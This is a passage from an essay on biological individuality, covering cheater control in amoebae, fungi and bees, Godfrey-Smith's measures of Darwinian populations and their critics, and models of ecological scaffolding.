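The amoeba evidence broadly agrees. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity*, researchers controlled how amoeba clones grew and dispersed, and found that high relatedness was enough to stop cheating mutants from spreading. An older study by Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, fits less well. They mixed eight wild strains and let them compete for ten social generations. One strain prevailed in all twelve populations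 at high relatedness, while three predominated in all twelve at low relatedness. Cheating did not account for the difference, so relatedness can evidently change which strains succeed in other ways too.

Some limits on cheaters don't depend on who founded the group. In WashU's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011), a university news report on the amoeba experiment, the biologist Joan Strassmann said that an amoeba that is too slippery falls off the slug and loses the benefits of the group. A 2024 paper, *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, found that cheaters burden the mixed fruiting bodies they join, probably making them less functional. In *Neurospora*, seven of the eight fusing lines still contained both cheaters and cooperators after 41 transfers, and in one of those seven the cheater had an advantage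 only while it was rare. Selection among the parts can therefore persist for a long time without destroying the whole.

### Keeping separate bodies separate

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* faces the same problem as the fungus, because neighbouring colonies often grow into one another. Clarke described two outcomes in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*. Either the colonies fuse and share one blood circulation, or an immune reaction destroys the vessels that connect them and scar tissue forms a barrier along the border.

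If two unrelated colonies of equal size fuse, the number of founders rises from one to two, and half of the variance between colonies becomes variance within them. Rejecting fusion prevents this and keeps the colonies distinct units that can succeed or fail separately. Biologists suspect that rejection protects a colony from cheaters, which could get their genes into more than half of the joint offspring after fusion.

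Fusion would give both partners a larger body and spare them a harmful fight, so they lose these benefits when they reject each other. Nevertheless, as Bastiaans and colleagues pointed out, the great majority of organisms that can fuse have some means of recognizing and rejecting others. In wild *Neurospora*, this recognition restricts fusion to close relatives, so the conditions in the team's low-relatedness lines would be unusual in nature. In some animals, cells from different individuals do mix. Marmoset twins usually exchange cells through linked placentas, and Godfrey-Smith used them as an example of bodies that contain the products of two fertilizations from birth.

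Skins and cell walls keep bodies apart without recognition, and so preserve the differences that a bottleneck has produced. Clarke suggested that the cell wall may have been one of the earliest barriers of this kind, when it enclosed previously independent chromosomes or fragments of RNA. In the fungus, internal walls are weak and nuclei move between compartments, so the nuclei, rather than the cells, are the main parties that cooperate or cheat.

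Workers that attack outsiders can do for an insect colony what skin does for a body. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008), a review of how insect societies enforce cooperation, describes one risk from outsiders, in which Asian honeybee workers enter unrelated, queenless colonies and lay eggs there. The host colony then raises males that do not carry its genes, so its output no longer reflects its own traits.

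### Germ and soma in bodies and colonies

Bottlenecks and boundaries limit how much the parts of a body differ. Germ-soma separation leaves the differences in place but stops the next generation from inheriting them. A mutant cell outside the germ line may outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants die with the body.

An old oak lacks this protection. Each branch grows by cell division at its tip and produces its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation at the tip can reach the seeds. Godfrey-Smith noted that the sex cells on two branches may have last shared an ancestor cell hundreds of years ago. Selection among an oak's branches can therefore affect what its offspring inherit, unlike selection among a dog's skin cells.

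Dividing an organism's cells into reproducers and helpers limits competition only where something other than a cell's own heritable traits determines which it becomes, as position does in many animal embryos. In *Dictyostelium*, cells become either spores or stalk, but a cell's own genes can affect which it becomes, and cheaters exploit this.

In a bee colony, the queen corresponds to an organism's germ line. Adult honeybee workers control the larvae's food, and only about 0.01% of females become queens. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so adults cannot control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reported that up to 20% of *Melipona* females develop into queens, far more than the colony can use, and that workers soon kill the surplus. A model in which each larva develops into the caste that benefits its own genes most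 predicts the same 20% for colonies whose queen mated once.

### Sex, fair meiosis and mitochondria

Sex can add a lot of variation between organisms. A parent with two different versions of each of ten genes, with each gene on a different chromosome, can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, genetically different eggs or sperm. But sex also breaks up successful combinations of genes, so offspring may resemble a successful parent less closely than a clone would. Sex therefore serves as demarcation only to the extent that the variation it adds is heritable.

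Fertilization also puts the genes of two parents into one body, where they can compete for places in the next generation. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally prevents this by giving each of a gene's two versions an equal chance of entering any sex cell. Offspring still inherit different versions, but selection can then favour a version only through its effect on how many offspring its carriers leave.

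The mouse gene variants that Lewontin described, which enter more than half of a male's successful sperm, show why fair meiosis matters. As a hypothetical example, suppose a variant enters 90% of a carrier's sex cells but reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fifth. For every offspring that an ordinary animal leaves, the carrier passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 copies of the variant, compared with 0.5 for a harmless variant under fair meiosis. The variant would therefore spread when rare, even though every animal that carries it leaves fewer offspring.

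Most animals limit competition among mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, by inheriting them only from the mother. Mitochondria descend from bacteria, still have some DNA of their own, and multiply partly independently of the cell. If both parents supplied them, a faster-multiplying line could displace the other inside the offspring even if it released energy less well. If each parent's mitochondria are uniform, inheriting them from one parent means the offspring starts with one line instead of two, and so with no genetic variation among its mitochondria. An egg contains many mitochondria, though, and they continue to mutate, so some competition remains possible.

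### Honeybees that eat one another's eggs

Worker honeybees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested whether workers stop one another from reproducing this way.

The prediction came from relatedness. A worker is related to her own son by 0.5 and to her brother, a son of the queen, by 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Relatedness between workers depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If k unrelated males father equal shares of the workers, it averages 0.25 + 0.5/k.

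| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | Relatedness to another worker's son | Predicted share of workers laying eggs without policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 54% |

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so genes that lead her to destroy other workers' eggs can spread. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. When Ratnieks and Visscher put queen-laid and worker-laid male eggs into colonies, the workers discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those survived. Once the eggs hatched, the workers did not discriminate between the larvae.

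Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how much workers lay in ordinary colonies. He collected nearly 2,000 male eggs from four colonies and used an enzyme marker to find those that the queen could not have laid. He found 8 among the 413 eggs collected within two hours of laying, but only 4 among the 1,549 collected after a night. In a separate test, worker-laid eggs disappeared at about 2.6% per minute, which removes half of them in 27 minutes. From these results, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs (the data are consistent with 4% to 14%), although only about 1 adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

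The workers remain genetically different and a few keep laying eggs, but egg-eating removes nearly all of the difference in how many sons they raise. Visscher described the colony's peace as the product of continuing conflict.

Policing also appears to discourage workers from laying eggs. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. In species where other colony members killed worker-laid eggs more effectively, a smaller proportion of workers laid any. Policing stops in colonies that have lost their queen, which allowed a second comparison. About 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs in these colonies, but only 0.01% to 0.1% do so when a queen is present.

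The last column of the table above comes from a model in the 2008 review by Ratnieks and Wenseleers. For large colonies, the model predicts that the share of laying workers is (1 − R)/(1 + R), where R is the relatedness between workers. The observed 40% is reasonably close to the predicted 54%, and across the ten species, queenless workers laid less where they were more closely related. In colonies with a queen, however, the species with more closely related workers had more laying workers. Relatedness thus seems to explain part of the workers' restraint, and policing most of the rest. The comparison between colonies with and without a queen is confounded, because a queenless colony is also about to die and has no more of the queen's eggs to raise. It also covers only ten species, which may differ in other ways that affect laying.

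### Whether conflict was the original reason

These experiments show what a mechanism does now but not why it first evolved, and the origins of some mechanisms have good alternative explanations. Bastiaans and colleagues noted that one-celled stages usually coincide with dispersal, which may have been their first advantage. A single cell travels more easily than a large body. In that case, the suppression of cheaters began as a side effect, and cooperation in the fungal lines would still have collapsed exactly as it did.

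Biologists have argued over several explanations for egg-eating. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, thought that their colleagues had concentrated on relatedness and neglected a simpler benefit. Workers that lay eggs may do less work for the colony, so a colony that stops them could be more productive whatever its family structure. They analysed 50 species and found no apparent effect of relatedness on how many males were workers' sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reported a larger analysis, of 90 species, that did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's, and 14% where they were more closely related to one another's.

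That hundredfold difference is hard to explain if relatedness played no part. But workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, such as the European hornet, where the relatedness argument predicts they would not. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accepted that policing must have other benefits there, including higher productivity, a shift in the ratio of females to males, and the chance for policing workers to lay their own eggs. They rejected the suggestion that honeybees are only clearing away dead eggs, because the bees do not police dead eggs laid by the queen.

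Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat worker-laid eggs, but this habit may not have evolved as policing. The workers very probably lay no eggs while a fertile queen is present. Even without a queen, established workers take about 60 days to produce their first eggs, and between 32% and 58% of queenless groups laid nothing in 160 days. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) questioned why policing would exist where there is almost nothing to police. It proposed that the ants may follow a general rule of destroying any egg that does not match the familiar scent of their own colony's brood, much as they recognize nestmates. On that account, the habit would have evolved to keep out other colonies' eggs, which is closer to demarcation.

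## Grading collectives by how they reproduce

Godfrey-Smith compares collectives by how they reproduce, asking how many founders start a new collective, which parts can be founders, and how closely the parts work together. Each of these is a matter of degree, so on his view being an individual in the evolutionary sense is too. Comparing collectives this way doesn't require knowing why their features evolved.

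Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, as a collection of things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection, and a Darwinian individual as any member of one. The definition is broad enough to include even the cells of a worker ant, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out in a 2011 review of Godfrey-Smith's book. The cells divide, daughter cells resemble their mothers, and mutations make some cells divide faster than others. But these cells have very little potential for change. Godfrey-Smith therefore separated paradigm populations, which can evolve complex new adaptations, from minimal ones, which only just meet the conditions for selection. In marginal cases, it is doubtful how far the conditions hold at all.

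### Five measures for a population

Godfrey-Smith proposed five measures for telling these cases apart, and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Measure | What it grades | Effect of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Abundance of variation | Selection has few differences to act on |
| H | Fidelity of heredity | Errors in copying destroy adaptations as fast as selection builds them |
| C | Smoothness of the fitness landscape: whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | The population gets stuck on poor designs |
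| S | How far differences in reproduction depend on the members' own character | Luck and circumstances decide who reproduces |
| α (alpha) | How far one member's reproduction reduces that of others | A successful type can multiply without displacing its rivals |

Low H can prevent selection from preserving an advantage. Suppose a molecule of 50 units is copied twice as often as its rivals, each unit is copied correctly 99% of the time, and any error destroys the advantage. About 60% of its copies are perfect (0.99⁵⁰), so it leaves 1.2 good copies for every copy a rival leaves, and it persists. With 100 units, only 37% of the copies are perfect, so the molecule leaves 0.73 good copies for every copy a rival leaves, which is too few for selection to preserve it. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Fidelity can also be too high, because perfect copying would produce no new variation.

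C matters because complex organs evolve through many small improvements. An eye can improve gradually if slightly sharper vision makes an animal slightly fitter. If similar animals instead differ greatly in fitness, a population may be unable to get from a simple eye to a better one without passing through less fit forms.

An animal's intrinsic properties are those that don't depend on what is around it. When lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other raises a large family, the difference in their reproduction is extrinsic. If most differences are like this, S is low and the population mainly drifts. Extrinsic advantages can be inherited, since a possum born on a good hillside tends to have its young there. But Godfrey-Smith argued that this can lead to little more than an increase in the number of possums living on good hillsides.

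Sterelny doubted that S captures what matters. Beavers with better dams left more offspring, and selection gradually improved the dams, although living behind a good dam is not an intrinsic property of a beaver. One could reply that the beavers differed intrinsically in how they built. That reply works less well for Sterelny's courtship example. In some birds, each partner may respond only to the other's last move, so neither carries the whole routine. Godfrey-Smith called this case awkward. He conceded that if the birds work this way, the ability to perform the display is not intrinsic to either, and he described the display as the joint product of two evolved traits.

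Sterelny preferred to ask why offspring resemble their parents. A population has more potential to evolve when the causes of the resemblance lie mostly within parents and offspring, as they do for a beaver's building behaviour but not for the hillside where a possum lives. This seems the better test, because it explains why differences in location produce little evolution while still allowing that beaver dams can evolve.

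### Reproductive competition and membership of a population

Selection can occur even when α is low, meaning that individuals compete little over reproduction. In Lewontin's example, two strains grew in broth without limiting each other, yet the faster one became more common. But competition can affect what evolves next. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes explaining why some existing types are common from explaining how a new kind arose, and α bears on the second.

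Suppose a second mutation is useful only to cells of the fast strain. In the unlimited broth, fast cells multiply at the same rate whether or not slow cells are present, so outgrowing the slow strain creates no additional fast cells in which the second mutation could occur. Now suppose the broth holds only 100 cells, starting with 50 of each strain, and any surplus washes away at random. The ratio of fast to slow cells quadruples every two hours, so the number of fast cells rises from 50 to 80 after two hours, to about 94 after four, and to more than 99 after eight. By displacing the slow cells, selection has nearly doubled the number of cells in which the second mutation could build on the first.

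Godfrey-Smith also used α to decide which organisms belong to one population. Sterelny described possums on two hills in Canberra that seldom meet because part of the city lies between them. The less the possums on one hill reduce the reproductive prospects of those on the other, the weaker the case for counting them as one population. A large forest is harder to classify because each tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. A single value of α does not distinguish such a forest from a population in which every member competes with every other.

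In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), Matthewson defended reproductive competition as a core attribute of paradigm populations but argued that they need another attribute too. He drew elements of it from the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. Templeton called organisms exchangeable if they can mix their genes through sex, or if their ecological needs are so alike that the descendants of one could replace those of another.

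Competition might not be enough. If hawks and foxes hunt the same scarce rabbits, each surviving hawk chick may mean fewer fox cubs. But a mutation that improves a hawk's wing can spread only among hawks, as its carriers replace other hawks. The biologist David Queller treated replaceability as part of what Godfrey-Smith's α means. It may be better to keep competition and replaceability separate, since animals can reduce one another's reproduction without being exchangeable.

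### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

None of these measures can be applied until someone has decided what is reproducing. Godfrey-Smith distinguished three kinds of reproducer:

- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterial cell, makes another of its kind with its own machinery and is not built from smaller things that can do the same.
- A collective reproducer has at least some parts that can reproduce largely through their own resources. Animals are collectives of cells, and a herd is a collective of animals.
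- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on machinery outside itself to copy it.

Scaffolded reproducers can be excellent evolvers. HIV depends on the cells it infects to make new virus particles, and those particles normally contain no material from the parent particle. The philosopher James Griesemer required offspring to be made partly from their parents' material. Godfrey-Smith rejected this requirement because viruses like HIV pass on small variations reliably and clearly evolve. In his later reply to Queller, he listed HIV among the paradigm evolvers. Scaffolded reproducers are distinctive because they lose their ability to reproduce if the scaffolding disappears.

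Genes raise a different problem because biologists can divide the same DNA into genes in too many ways. Queller suggested treating each variable position in the DNA, usually a single letter, as a gene with its own population. This makes genes countable, but Godfrey-Smith replied that each population would then contain only four possible types. Once all four were present, nothing new could evolve, and the smoothness of the population's fitness landscape would hardly be a meaningful question. A letter's success would also depend heavily on the letters around it, so S would be low. Longer stretches of DNA avoid these problems but have unclear boundaries. He therefore still regarded most genes as marginal cases, with possible exceptions such as transposons, which move around the genome as units.

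### B, G and I

For collectives, Godfrey-Smith added three measures of reproduction. B is the narrowness of the bottleneck. G is reproductive specialization, the extent to which only some parts can found the next collective. I is overall integration. The philosopher Richard Burian, in his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, described integration as including division of labour, mutual dependence of the parts and maintenance of a boundary between inside and outside.

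Godfrey-Smith plotted collectives in a space with these three dimensions. Humans are in the paradigm corner, where all three values are high. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another of the 2011 reviewers, observed that humans share important similarities with oaks and *Volvox* that they do not share with aspens and buffalo herds. The biology of these cases helps explain why.

| Collective | How a new one starts (B) | Which parts can found it (G) | How the parts work together (I) |
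|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One fertilized egg | A germ line set aside early in life | Organs depend on one another |
| *Volvox carteri* | One cell | Specialized germ cells | Cells swim together as a sphere |
| Oak | One fertilized egg, in an acorn | Sex cells from many separate branches | Branches share a trunk and roots |
| Aspen trunk grown from a root | Many cells | No separate germ line | Trunks share roots but can live apart |
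| Sponge | One fertilized egg, or a many-celled fragment | No fixed germ line | Cells are loosely organized, but most biologists count the whole as an organism |
| Slime mould (*Dictyostelium*) | Up to hundreds of thousands of cells that gather | Spores but not stalk cells | Cells crawl and build together for a short time |
| Buffalo herd | A group that splits off from a larger herd | Many members can breed | Animals move together but feed and breed individually |

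The human and the herd are at opposite ends on every measure, while the other cases are mixed. An oak has a narrower bottleneck than a slime mould, but the slime mould has a clearer division between reproductive and non-reproductive parts. A species' scores can also depend on how it reproduces. An aspen that grows from a seed begins as a single cell, unlike one that grows from a root.

This approach avoids some arguments about where to draw the line. A biologist can ask how wolf packs form, which wolves breed in them, how much the members depend on one another, and whether any of this is changing, without first deciding whether a pack counts as reproducing when it splits.

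### How a body makes its cells less Darwinian

The two sets of measures are connected because how a collective reproduces affects the population of its parts. A narrow bottleneck reduces V among the cells of a body. An early germ line reduces S, because a cell's place in the embryo determines whether its descendants can reach the next generation.

Godfrey-Smith called this change de-Darwinizing. The free-living ancestors of our cells belonged to paradigm populations. The cells of a human body still divide, vary and pass on their differences, but they belong to a marginal population. The change is not complete, because S rises again among the cells of a tumour.

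Selection among the parts can continue even when G is high. In slime moulds, a cell's own genes can affect whether it becomes a spore, so S remains high enough for cheaters to spread.

### Partnerships that are adapted but do not reproduce

Some impressive products of evolution rank low when collectives are graded by how they reproduce. Bullhorn acacias house ants in hollow structures and sometimes feed them, and the ants guard the tree. Sterelny argued that the tree and its ants are a complex adapted unit, although they are at best a marginal Darwinian individual. If he is right, being a marginal individual does not always mean that selection is weak.

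Godfrey-Smith accepted that the combination of acacia and ant colony is adapted but denied that it is a unit of selection. The trees and the colonies each reproduce, but a new tree does not normally get its ants from its parent's colony, and one colony may replace another on the same tree. He explained the partnership by two histories of selection, one among ants and one among acacias, in which each population was part of the other's environment. Clarke treats *Medicago* plants and their root bacteria in much the same way.

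The bobtail squid shows that a bottleneck, in which a collective starts from only a few cells, is not enough for the collective to reproduce. A young squid usually starts the colony of glowing bacteria in its light organ with 6 to 12 cells, but it picks these up from the seawater rather than inheriting them from its parent. A successful pairing of squid and bacteria therefore has no offspring pairings that resemble it.

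Such partnerships could become individuals. Godfrey-Smith imagined ants that recognized the seedlings of their own tree, protected them, and sent part of the colony to live in each one when it was large enough. Successful pairings of colony and tree would then have new pairings as offspring. If the partners also came to need each other to reproduce, selection could begin to act on them as a unit.

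### Particular features or any feature with the same effect

Clarke and Godfrey-Smith both tie individuality to natural selection, but they disagree about what a biologist should look for. Godfrey-Smith names three features of a collective, while Clarke accepts any mechanism that has the right effect on selection. *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality* (Sterner 2015) quotes Clarke's remark that it doesn't matter what succeeded in stopping selection among a pig's cells, "only that something did".

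The two views differ on Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that growers have propagated by cuttings for hundreds of years. A new vine grows from a many-celled cutting rather than a single cell, so it would rank low on B. It would also rank low on G, because cuttings carry all the main tissues of the old vine into the new one and don't depend on a germ line.

The growing tips of a grapevine have three layers of cells, and each layer mainly produces more of itself. In Pinot meunier, the outer layer carries a mutation that makes the plant smaller than Pinot noir, with different leaves and earlier fruit. Every cutting includes all three layers, so the mixture has survived, probably since the Middle Ages. Godfrey-Smith noted that an outer-layer cell in a French vine is more closely related to an outer-layer cell in a New Zealand vine than to the inner-layer cell beside it.

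For Clarke, what matters is how much selection is possible among the cells. As long as the layers stay separate, each new vine receives all three, so one layer cannot replace another by growing faster. A mutant can still take over within its own layer, and the vines still differ from other grapes in ways that they pass on. Clarke could reasonably rate such a vine higher than B and G alone would suggest. Godfrey-Smith could accept that the vines can evolve, since he allows that strawberry plants can evolve through their runners, so the disagreement is about how good an individual the vine is, and why.

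The fungus *Neurospora* presents the opposite problem. Every line in the evolution experiment passed through single-celled spores, a bottleneck that usually limits the spread of cheaters, but cheaters still spread in the lines that could fuse. Together, the fungus and the grape suggest that B and G are evidence about selection among the parts rather than substitutes for measuring it.

Sterner nevertheless thought Godfrey-Smith's approach more useful in practice. A biologist can often establish whether an organism starts from one cell, but measuring every effect on selection may be impossible. Clarke's approach also requires biologists to decide what belongs to the group. Sterner's example is a clump of genetically identical cells with a parasite that their descendants inherit. If the parasite counts as a member, its competition with the cells takes place inside the group and makes the group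 less of an individual. Otherwise, the same competition is part of the group's surroundings. If each of ten species of gut bacteria might belong to an animal, there are 1,024 possible groups to compare.

Sterner also found a gap in Godfrey-Smith's account, which shows why a bottleneck, a germ line and integration matter, but not why these three should matter most. Their importance might reflect accidents of evolution on Earth, something necessary about collectives, or the limits of present knowledge. Clarke warned against assuming that features that matter in plants will also matter in bacteria or insect societies. For unfamiliar collectives, Clarke's question is safer, though harder to answer.

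### Whether the measures share a scale

Treating the measures as dimensions of a space suggests giving them numerical values, and Queller described the population measures as scores from zero to one. Some measures can be made exact in a narrow setting. B, for example, can be made exact when unrelated founders contribute equally. Burian thought that Godfrey-Smith's crude measures could be refined into quantitative ones where appropriate.

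The philosopher Cailin O'Connor was more doubtful in her 2012 review of Godfrey-Smith's book. A population's members may inherit some traits faithfully and others poorly, so it is unclear what a single value of H would describe. She made a similar point about C with two imaginary populations. The first has a fitness landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere, while the second has one that is half flat and half rugged. If flat scores 1 and rugged scores 0, both populations could average 0.5. But selection could gradually improve the first population, while in the second it would have no direction on the flat half and few usable paths on the rugged half.

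Godfrey-Smith had anticipated trouble with measurement, so he replaced numbers with high, intermediate and low values, or perhaps only high and low, and called the space "a heuristic device". O'Connor replied that coarser values do not help with her example, because neither population is obviously higher than the other. Adding dimensions would help, but the space would lose the simplicity that makes it useful.

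Even with perfect measurements, any single score for individuality would depend on how the parameters are weighted. Suppose one collective scores 0.9 on B and 0.2 on G, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first averages 0.55 and the second 0.50. If G counts double, the first averages 0.43 and the second 0.57. Godfrey-Smith's account doesn't specify the weights, and the right ones probably depend on the trait and the species.

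The five population measures cannot be averaged either. A population with no heredity would average 0.8 if its other four scores were perfect, even though it cannot respond to selection. Multiplying the scores would correctly give that population zero, but it would also give zero to Lewontin's broth, where selection changes the population although α is zero. A ranking is therefore safe only when one case scores at least as high as the other on every measure, as a human does against a buffalo herd. An oak and a slime mould cannot be ranked without first choosing what the comparison is for.

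## The view that surroundings can make a group an individual

Some biologists and philosophers argue that a group can become a unit of selection before it has evolved bottlenecks, a germ line or integration of its own, because its surroundings supply what it lacks. They call this ecological scaffolding. Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, defined an ecological scaffold as an environmental structure that enables individuals at one level to show variation, reproduction and heredity at a higher level.

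Scaffolding is a second answer to the chicken-and-egg problem that Clarke addressed with her sticky cells. It requires only suitable surroundings, without the lucky mutation that began her story. In a pond, for example, bacteria can form mats around the stems of reeds, where they reach oxygen at the surface. The mats are separate because the reeds stand apart. When a mat collapses, cells from another mat can colonize the empty reed. The mats therefore have something like births and deaths, although the bacteria have evolved no trait for making mats reproduce.

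### Patches, dispersal and timing

In 2020 Black, Bourrat and Rainey turned this idea into a mathematical model. The environment consists of separate patches, each with a fixed supply of food, and the same cycle repeats:

1. One cell lands in each patch and multiplies.
2. The food runs down until deaths outnumber births.
3. After a fixed time, something such as wind or a tide carries cells to fresh patches, one cell to each. The more living cells a patch holds at that moment, the more new patches it is likely to found.

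Cells never move between patches at any other time, so the patches meet Lewontin's conditions. Patches differ because different cells founded them, patches with more surviving cells leave more offspring patches, and an offspring patch resembles its parent because its founder came from the parent patch.

The timing of dispersal decides which cells do best. If x is the number of cells in a patch, y the food left and N the food at the start, then

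dx/dt = βxy/N − x and dy/dt = −βxy/N

Here β is the rate at which cells divide when food is plentiful, and one unit of time is the average life of a cell. Births slow down as the food disappears, but deaths do not. Solving the equations for two founders, each with a million units of food, gives roughly these numbers of living cells:

| Founder | At time 10 | At time 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (β = 1.8) | 3,000 | 350 |
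| Slow (β = 1.5) | 150 | 28,000 |

If dispersal comes early, the fast patch founds about 20 times as many new patches as the slow one. If it comes late, the slow patch founds about 80 times as many as the fast one, because the fast cells ran short of food long before and have been dying since. Fast cells would always outgrow slow ones in a shared patch, so slow cells can succeed only because each patch has a single founder. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes this as a tradeoff between doing well inside a patch and reaching new ones.

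Black, Bourrat and Rainey then let growth rates mutate, starting from 1.8 and with an upper limit of 2. With dispersal at time 10, the growth rate rose to the limit. With dispersal at time 30, selection between patches overcame selection inside them, so the growth rate fell and patches came to hold more living cells when dispersal arrived.

In a second version of the model, cells could also produce sterile cells, which ate food but could neither divide nor disperse. Selection eliminated the sterile cells when they did nothing useful. When they helped other cells disperse and dispersal came late, the probability of producing one at each division evolved to about 15%. This resembles germ-soma separation, and it evolved in groups that only the environment held together. But the modellers built in the sterile cells and their benefit, so the result shows that selection can favour this division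 of labour but doesn't explain how it first appears.

Growth rates still fell when patches had different amounts of time to grow, although offspring patches resembled their parents less. The paper also predicts that extra founders would weaken selection between patches, which is consistent with the arithmetic of bottlenecks.

### Breeding communities of two kinds of cell

A single founding cell automatically gives patches heredity, but this doesn't work for a community of two kinds of cell, because one cell cannot found both. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) modelled communities of red and blue cells. A breeder selects for purple communities, in which the two kinds of cell are equally numerous. In each round, the breeder discards the communities furthest from purple and replaces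 them with offspring of the others.

At first, purple communities often have offspring of the wrong colour, partly by chance. If each new community starts with ten cells drawn at random from an evenly mixed parent, only about a quarter will start with exactly five of each colour (252 of 1,024 equally likely draws). Growth rates also matter, since a faster-growing red type will take over even when the colours start out equal. The breeder can keep discarding failures, but the survivors pass on little of what made them successful.

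Doulcier and colleagues therefore let mutations change how fast the cells grew and how strongly each type held back the other. Selection between communities favoured interactions that pulled the mixture back towards purple as a community grew, so a new community that began with too many red cells could still end up purple. The breeder had imposed reproduction from outside, but the cells' evolved interactions now made offspring communities resemble their parents.

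The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding* page describes a device that can apply this kind of selection to living cells in droplets. Mutations change a droplet's colour, and the device marks dim droplets for extinction and splits each of the brightest into two offspring. A droplet cannot reproduce without the device. Droplets differ from Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses, because the cells inside copy themselves and only the group needs outside help.

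### Fast deer and fast herds

The main objection is that a scaffolded group is only a collection of cells in a structured environment. Black, Bourrat and Rainey partly agreed. They said that their patches were not multicellular organisms and would immediately lose their Darwinian-like properties without the separate food supplies and the means of dispersal.

Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, pressed the objection with an example based on one from the biologist George Williams, who pointed out that a herd of fast deer is also a fast herd. In the example, grass grows in scattered patches and each herd keeps to one. Faster herds escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which are also fast. The herds therefore vary, differ in success and pass on their differences, and the patches keep them physically apart.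 But the speed of each deer may explain all of this, in which case the herd is no more a unit of selection than Clarke's groups of giraffes sorted on paper.

Bourrat therefore distinguished three ways in which a group can meet Lewontin's conditions:

- Pseudo-Darwinian: it meets them only because an observer chose to group things that way.
- Darwinian-like: something in the environment makes it meet them.
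- Darwinian: its own internal mechanisms make it meet them, and give it some resilience when conditions change.

In his view, only the last is a genuine individual, and the wider the range of disturbances it can withstand, the more of an individual it is.

The deer example is a weaker objection to the patch model than it seems, because a fast-growing cell eats food that its neighbours need, whereas one deer's speed need not affect its neighbour's chances. A slow cell survives until late dispersal if its neighbours are also slow, but probably not if they are fast. Its success depends on its group as well as on its own growth rate, so selection between patches is more than a by-product of differences between cells. However, the patches still depend on their surroundings, which is Bourrat's other objection.

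### How a group could outgrow its scaffold

Bourrat's solution is endogenization, in which a group comes to produce for itself the properties that its environment first imposed. He simulated cells whose growth rate was linked to how readily they dispersed, first without a scaffold, then with one, and then without it again. The properties that had evolved under the scaffold persisted after he removed it, and small new mutations did not displace them. In the 2020 model, those properties would have disappeared.

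Watson and colleagues, quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), reached a similar conclusion while criticizing scaffolding for relying on "fortuitous extrinsic conditions". Once cells benefit from living in groups, selection can favour traits that keep the groups together, and the groups can then outlast the original conditions.

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of one model to show that this does not always happen. Each time a cell eats a unit of food, it either divides or leaves for an empty patch. When the food is gone, the remaining cells die and the patch refills. In the first version, a cell divides with a fixed probability, whatever its neighbours do. Each patch size favours one value of that probability, so when the patches return to their old size, the probability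 evolves back to its old value.

In the second version, a cell's chance of dividing depends on whether it is alone. The trait θ (theta) is the probability that a lone cell divides, and a cell that shares its patch divides with probability 1 − θ. If θ is 1, a lone cell always divides and a cell that shares its patch always leaves. The patch then alternates between one cell and two, and every two units of food produce one departing cell. A patch with 100 units sends out 50 cells, the most possible.

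In patches with 100 units of food, two values of θ are stable, about 0.41 and 1, with a dip in fitness between them at about 0.66. A population that starts at 0.5 settles at 0.41, since moving towards 1 would take it through less fit forms. In patches with 20 units there is no dip, and the population evolves towards 1. If the patches then return to 100 units, a population that has crossed the dip stays near 1, while one that has not can fall back. This is called hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on its past conditions as well as its present ones.

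From this, Doulcier and colleagues derived three requirements for endogenization. The old and new traits must both be stable without the scaffold, the old trait must be unstable under it, and the scaffold must last long enough for the population to get past the dip. By this standard, they classed the trait selected in the 2020 work on communities as evolutionarily unstable, meaning that new mutants would eventually replace it.

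Their model shows that coordination can outlast the conditions that produced it, but Bourrat's account also needs a large body to be able to evolve in patches and then live without them. The model does not show this, because they changed the size of the patches but never removed them, and new patches always began with one cell. The perfectly coordinated groups also contained only one or two cells at a time, and the hysteresis tended to disappear in larger groups.

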